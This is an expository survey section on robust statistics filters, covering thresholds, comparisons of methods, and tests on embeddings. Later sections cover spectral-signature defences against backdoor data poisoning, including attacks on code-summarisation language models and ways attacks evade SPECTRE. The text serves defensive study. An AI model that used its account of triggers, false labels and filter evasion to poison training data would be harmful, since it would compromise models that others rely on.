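When Diakonikolas and colleagues first implemented their filter as the theory describes it, it removed no outliers in many realistic cases because of the constants in the tail bound. The filter cuts at a distance T + s from the mean only if the share of points beyond it exceeds 8e^(−T²/2) plus a small term, where the slack s allows for the shift in the mean. Suppose ε = 0.1 and all the outliers are 4 units from μ. They shift the mean by 0.4, which leaves them 3.6 from the new mean. The slack is 1.1, so the cut can catch them only if T is at most 2.5, and at T = 2.5 the bound is 35 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of the points lie that far out, so the filter removes nothing.

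First, they measured distances from the median of the projected points instead of the mean. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the mean is off by 0.5 along v, but the median by less than 0.07. Second, they used a binary search to adjust how quickly the tail bound falls with distance, until the filter removes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. The search greatly improved accuracy, especially for covariance estimation, but it makes the filter depend heavily on the user's value of ε.

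### A map of Europe with outliers

A 2008 study of 1,387 Europeans found that plotting their genetic data along the two directions of largest variance produces a recognisable map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, added artificial outliers and tried to recover the map. Pruning by distance failed. The filter's covariance estimate recovered most of the map. Among the other methods, only that of Lai and colleagues gave a meaningful picture, and it was more distorted. The results were judged by eye because the true covariance is unknown.

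The filter also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers among mostly Western Europeans. These removals hardly matter for a map of the main pattern, but they would matter in a study of the smaller groups.

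### Several clusters of outliers

A basic filter looks at one direction at a time. Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, argue that it may therefore remove many inliers when the outliers form several clusters. Their alternative looks for the smallest set of points whose removal brings the variance below a known bound:

1. Start with the coordinate-wise median as the centre.
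2. Find the fewest points to remove so that the rest have a small enough second moment around the centre in every direction.
3. Make the mean of the remaining points the new centre, and repeat until the number of removed points stops falling.

Step 2 is hard to solve exactly. The ℓ1 version is a semidefinite program that allows fractions of points to be removed and minimises the total removed. The ℓp version instead minimises a sum of powers of these fractions, which favours removing whole points. Neither version requires ε as an input, but both require the variance bound.

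One test used 2,000 points in 100 dimensions. The true mean was at the origin, and the outliers formed two clusters at (√50, √50, 0, …, 0) and (√50, −√50, 0, …, 0). The table shows the distance from each estimate to the mean of the inliers. The values in the plain mean column were calculated from the cluster positions.

| Outliers | Plain mean | Filter | Quantum-entropy scores | Lai and colleagues | ℓ1 method |
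|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.087 | 0.773 | 0.245 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 0.089 | 0.497 | 0.496 | 0.013 |
| 30% | 2.12 | 0.091 | 0.508 | 0.871 | 0.017 |

The filter's error hardly changes as outliers are added, so outliers left in the data probably don't cause it. Removing about 12 per cent of the inliers at random would produce an error of 0.087, which fits the explanation that the filter removes too many inliers. But sampling error already puts the inliers' mean about 0.24 from the true mean. If the two errors are unrelated, the filter's error raises the total only from 0.24 to 0.25. The ℓ1 method gets much closer to the inliers' mean, but that makes little difference to the estimate of the true mean.

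The difference was larger on photographs. Liu and colleagues estimated an average face from 100 frontal portraits mixed with 40 images that were turned, or smiling and upside down. Each image had 1,080 pixels. The error was 667 for the plain mean, 250 for the coordinate-wise median, 228 for the filter, 73 for the ℓ1 method and 18 for the ℓp method. The filter was barely better than the median, though this test had 29 per cent outliers and far fewer samples than dimensions.

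Anderson and Phillips later tested a 2022 version of the ℓp method by the same three researchers. On 500 Gaussian points in 500 dimensions, it took about 18 minutes, while a filter took less than a second, and its error was no lower than the filter's. Dong and colleagues' quantum-entropy scores did poorly in one of the two studies but were the most consistent method in the other, from 2025. The results may therefore depend as much on thresholds and other settings as on the methods.

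### Too few samples for the threshold

For identity covariance, the standard code uses a threshold of 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 for ε = 0.1. The sample covariance of 500 clean points in 500 dimensions has a top eigenvalue of about 4, by the earlier formula (1 + √(d/n))². Getting it below 1.69 takes more than about 5,500 points.

Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

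where t = 10 is a safety margin. The new threshold is 6.0 for n = d = 500 and 10.8 for n = 200. The table gives average errors over five runs with 10 per cent outliers in 500 dimensions.

| Method | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 | Seconds, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
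| Quantum-entropy filter, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum-entropy filter, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Lai and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| ℓp method, usual threshold | 1.62 | 5.62 | 1,077 |
| ℓp method, new threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

With the usual threshold, filters did far worse than the plain mean because they removed nearly all the points. An error of 13.49 is typical of the mean of about three points, and an error of 20.81 is typical of a single point. With the new threshold, the filters nearly matched the inliers' mean, whose expected error is 1.05 for n = 500 and 1.67 for n = 200.

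The higher threshold also lets more outliers through. For n = d = 500, a cluster containing 10 per cent of the points could lie about 6 units from μ and shift the mean by 0.6 without triggering the filter. This shift is smaller than the sampling error, so raising the threshold loses little accuracy.

No method did better than the plain mean when the adversary only deleted the most extreme inliers in one direction, which leaves no excess variance to detect.

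### Unknown ε and unknown variance

Most experiments give the filter the true ε, as Sever's did. Anderson and Phillips also varied the assumed value and found that the best methods were not very sensitive to it as long as it was at least the true ε. They cite a 2022 theorem by Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar that shows how to turn an estimator that needs ε into one that performs about as well without it.

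Misjudging the variance does more damage. If the inliers have an unknown variance σ² in every direction, Anderson and Phillips estimate σ² from the average squared distance to the sample mean and rescale the data. Outliers can inflate this estimate, so the filter removes too few points. They also tried a robust estimate, but it was often too low. The rescaled inliers then exceeded the threshold even without outliers, and the filter again removed far too many points. With the simpler estimate, filters did nearly as well as with a known variance, though the basic filter was sometimes slightly less accurate.

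### Embeddings of words and images

Real data rarely have the same variance in every direction. Anderson and Phillips tested this case with embeddings, the vectors that neural networks use to represent words or images. They had a language model write 400 sentences that use "field" for farmland and 400 that use it for an area of study. Four other language models each converted every occurrence of the word into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. Anderson and Phillips then replaced up to 45 per cent of the farmland vectors with vectors for the other meaning and estimated the farmland mean from the mixture.

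The basic filter failed badly with all four models, even with the new threshold and rescaled data. It was also worse than the plain mean when there were no planted outliers. Rescaling normalizes only the average variance. If the inliers vary much more in some directions than in others, the top eigenvalue stays above the threshold and the filter removes good points.

The quantum-entropy filter was nearly as accurate as the inliers' mean, but only with an extra rule that stopped it once it had removed a 2ε fraction of the points. Without this rule, it was also much less accurate than the inliers' mean. The rule barely helped the basic filter, perhaps because that filter ranks points along a single direction, in which the inliers may naturally vary a lot.

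A similar pattern appeared when Anderson and Phillips mixed embeddings of dog images into embeddings of cat images, and embeddings of unpleasant words into embeddings of pleasant ones. On the image data, the basic filter did no better than the plain mean even with many more samples than dimensions, so scarce data cannot be the only cause. A much simpler method, which averages the data in groups and then takes the median of those averages in each coordinate, did well on the image data and the "field" data.

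Heavier tails hurt the filters less than uneven covariance did. On simulated inliers with Laplace or Poisson coordinates, the filters did about as well as on Gaussian data. On inliers from a multivariate t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that the sample mean is a poor estimator, the filters had smaller errors than the sample mean of the inliers.

### Backdoors in training data

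In a backdoor attack, someone adds training examples that carry a small mark and a false label. A model trained on them behaves normally until the mark appears in an input. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use one round of filtering to find such examples:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the vectors by which a late layer of the network represents the examples.
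3. Score the examples along the top eigenvector, as a filter does.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every label, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The method works on a network's internal representations because the signal is too weak in the pixels. A network that has learned to use the mark represents marked images differently from clean ones. The lengths of these representation vectors overlap too much to separate the two groups, but their projections onto the top eigenvector can separate them.

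Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the two groups each have variance at most σ² in every direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart (about 11σ for ε = 0.05). The difference between the means then mostly determines the top eigenvector, and a cutoff along it misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group.

One test of filtering used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Adding 250 marked images to one label made a network misclassify about 90 per cent of marked test images, while its accuracy on clean ones remained at 92 to 93 per cent. The filter removed many, and often all, of the marked training images. After retraining, the network's misclassification rate for marked images was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter also discards clean images. If it removes 375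 images from every label, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed are clean.

Detecting backdoors is harder than estimating a mean because a backdoor can still work even if only a few poisoned examples remain. Tran and colleagues report that the robust training methods of the time, which aim to protect a model's overall accuracy, could not reliably detect the poisoned examples.

### Correcting for uneven variance

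If clean representations vary a lot in some direction, the top eigenvector may point in that direction instead of towards the poisoned examples. Suppose the clean vectors have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along all the others, and 5 per cent of the data are poisoned and lie 5 units from the clean mean along one of the low-variance directions. The variance of the whole dataset is then 95 along the high-variance direction and 2.1 along the direction of the poisoned points. The filter scores points along the high-variance direction, where the poisoned ones are at the centre, so it removes only clean data.

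SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, robustly estimates the covariance of the clean points and rescales the data so that these points vary equally in all directions. In the example, the variance along the wide direction falls to about 1, and the largest variance is now 2.1. SPECTRE then ranks the points by quantum-entropy scores.

The covariance estimate has to be robust. Rescaling with the ordinary sample covariance gives the whole dataset a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, so variance no longer shows which directions contain outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which uses SPECTRE, constructs attacks in which filtering without rescaling, or after non-robust rescaling, never lowers the share of poisoned data.

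Some attacks can also evade SPECTRE. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against backdoors hidden in small synthetic training sets. SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors in code models

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that write short summaries of code. The attacker inserts harmless extra code or renames variables, and pairs each altered program with the same false summary. The change is either fixed, generated at random from a grammar, or adapted to the surrounding program. Without a defence, all the attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time, even when only 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

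Previous work on code models usually scored examples along the top 10 eigenvectors and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues compared these settings with 28 other combinations. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded after the defence, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones.

| Inserted change | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
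|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| From a grammar | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adapted to the program | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Le and colleagues count six cases out of nine in which the usual settings were not the best, though the attack's success rate differs in only five. No combination of settings was best in every case. With 1 per cent poisoning, the attack's success rate averaged 11 per cent for settings with at least 10 eigenvectors and 98 per cent for settings with fewer. At higher poisoning rates, fewer eigenvectors did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

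The best settings are hard to find in practice. Le and colleagues identified them by retraining the model after each defence and attacking it again, which requires knowing the attack. They also propose a guide that takes less computation, the share of the remaining data that is clean. It predicted the attack's success much better than the share of poisoned samples removed did. But calculating either share requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Defenders don't normally know the poisoning rate either, so they can't use it to decide how many samples to remove.

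In a test on the newer model Qwen2.5-Coder, very few poisoned samples were enough for the attack to succeed. The grammar method poisoned 1 per cent of the samples, and the defence, with its usual settings, removed about 96 per cent of these. Fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the remaining samples were poisoned, yet the attack still succeeded every time. Using 50 eigenvectors reduced its success rate to 50 per cent, but attacks using the fixed change still succeeded every time.

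### Filtering updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train one model without sharing their data. Each user's device sends an update, such as a gradient, to a server that averages the updates. The server can filter them in the same way as messages from corrupted workers, but the earlier comparison of such methods used only 100 parameters. With 1,000 users and a million parameters, the server has to process a billion numbers on each pass through the updates. For ε = 0.05, the general bound for soft down-weighting allows up to 101 rounds of filtering per training step, each with several passes.

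There are also far fewer updates than dimensions, so a filter with the usual threshold would probably remove nearly all of them.

Splitting each update into blocks of coordinates and filtering each block separately avoids both problems because the blocks are small, but it weakens the guarantee. If the error in each of B blocks is of order √ε, the squared errors add up, so the total error is of order √(Bε). For ε = 0.05 and 1,000 blocks, √(Bε) is 7.1, compared with 0.22 for a filter applied to all the coordinates together with enough users.

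An adversary can exploit this by moving its updates 1/√ε ≈ 4.5 units away from the honest mean in every block. The variance within each block is then about 2, which may not trigger a filter with a constant threshold. The variance is about 950 along the direction that combines all the blocks, so a filter on the full updates would easily detect the attack. If each block has only one coordinate, the method has the same weakness as the coordinate-wise median, and its error can grow with √d.

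### When inliers come from different groups

The guarantees apply when the inliers are samples from one distribution with bounded covariance. Users of a federated system may have very different data, and examples with different labels may produce different gradients. A mixture of groups still counts as one distribution, but the differences between the groups add to its variance.

A server cannot tell from the filter's scores alone whether a small distant group of users is honest. Suppose 2 per cent of honest users have updates centred 20 units from everyone else's. They add 0.02 × 0.98 × 20² = 7.8 to the variance along that direction. A filter whose threshold assumes a variance of about 1 will probably remove them all, which shifts the mean by 0.4. The server could raise the threshold to about 9 to keep them. But if all honest users' updates are in fact alike, an adversary with 5 per cent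 of the users can then place its updates about 13 units away and shift the mean by 0.65.

Anderson and Phillips simulated inliers from three equally large Gaussian groups. The coordinates of each group's mean were all −1, all 0 or all 1. In 500 dimensions, the means of neighbouring groups are about 22 units apart, and the variance along the line through the means is about 334. The outliers were centred one step beyond the outermost group, with every coordinate equal to 2. The filters usually still did better than the plain mean, but the basic filter became much less accurate as the share of outliers rose, and the quantum-entropy filter had large errors at some settings. Anderson and Phillips suggest that some methods may have removed all of one group.

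When group membership is known, filtering each group separately avoids the problem. Tran and colleagues do this by computing a separate eigenvector for each label. But in federated learning, the server often doesn't know the groups, and a small group may have too few members to filter separately.

### Data streams that change over time

The inliers' distribution can also change over time, and sometimes the goal is to detect this change. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that raise an alarm when the mean of a data stream changes. Such monitors are useful for internet traffic, stock markets and factory production. Each observation may be contaminated with probability up to ε, as in Huber's model, and the contamination can change from one observation to the next.

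For one-dimensional data with a bounded v-th moment, no monitor can reliably detect a jump in the mean smaller than order ε^(1−1/v). The same limit applies to the error in estimating a mean, and it is about 0.03 when ε = 0.01 and v = 4. For a jump of size κ between this limit and 1, the shortest possible delay in detecting it is of order log(Δ/α)/κ² observations, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the number of observations before the change and α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For example, detecting a jump of 0.1 after 10,000 observations, with α = 0.05, takes on the order of 1,200 more observations.

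Tang and colleagues discuss filters as one way to estimate a mean robustly. Monitoring, however, only requires detecting whether the mean has changed, so for high-dimensional data they adapt a test from *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*. Their version tolerates both contamination and heavy tails but, unlike a filter, assumes that the inliers' coordinates are independent.
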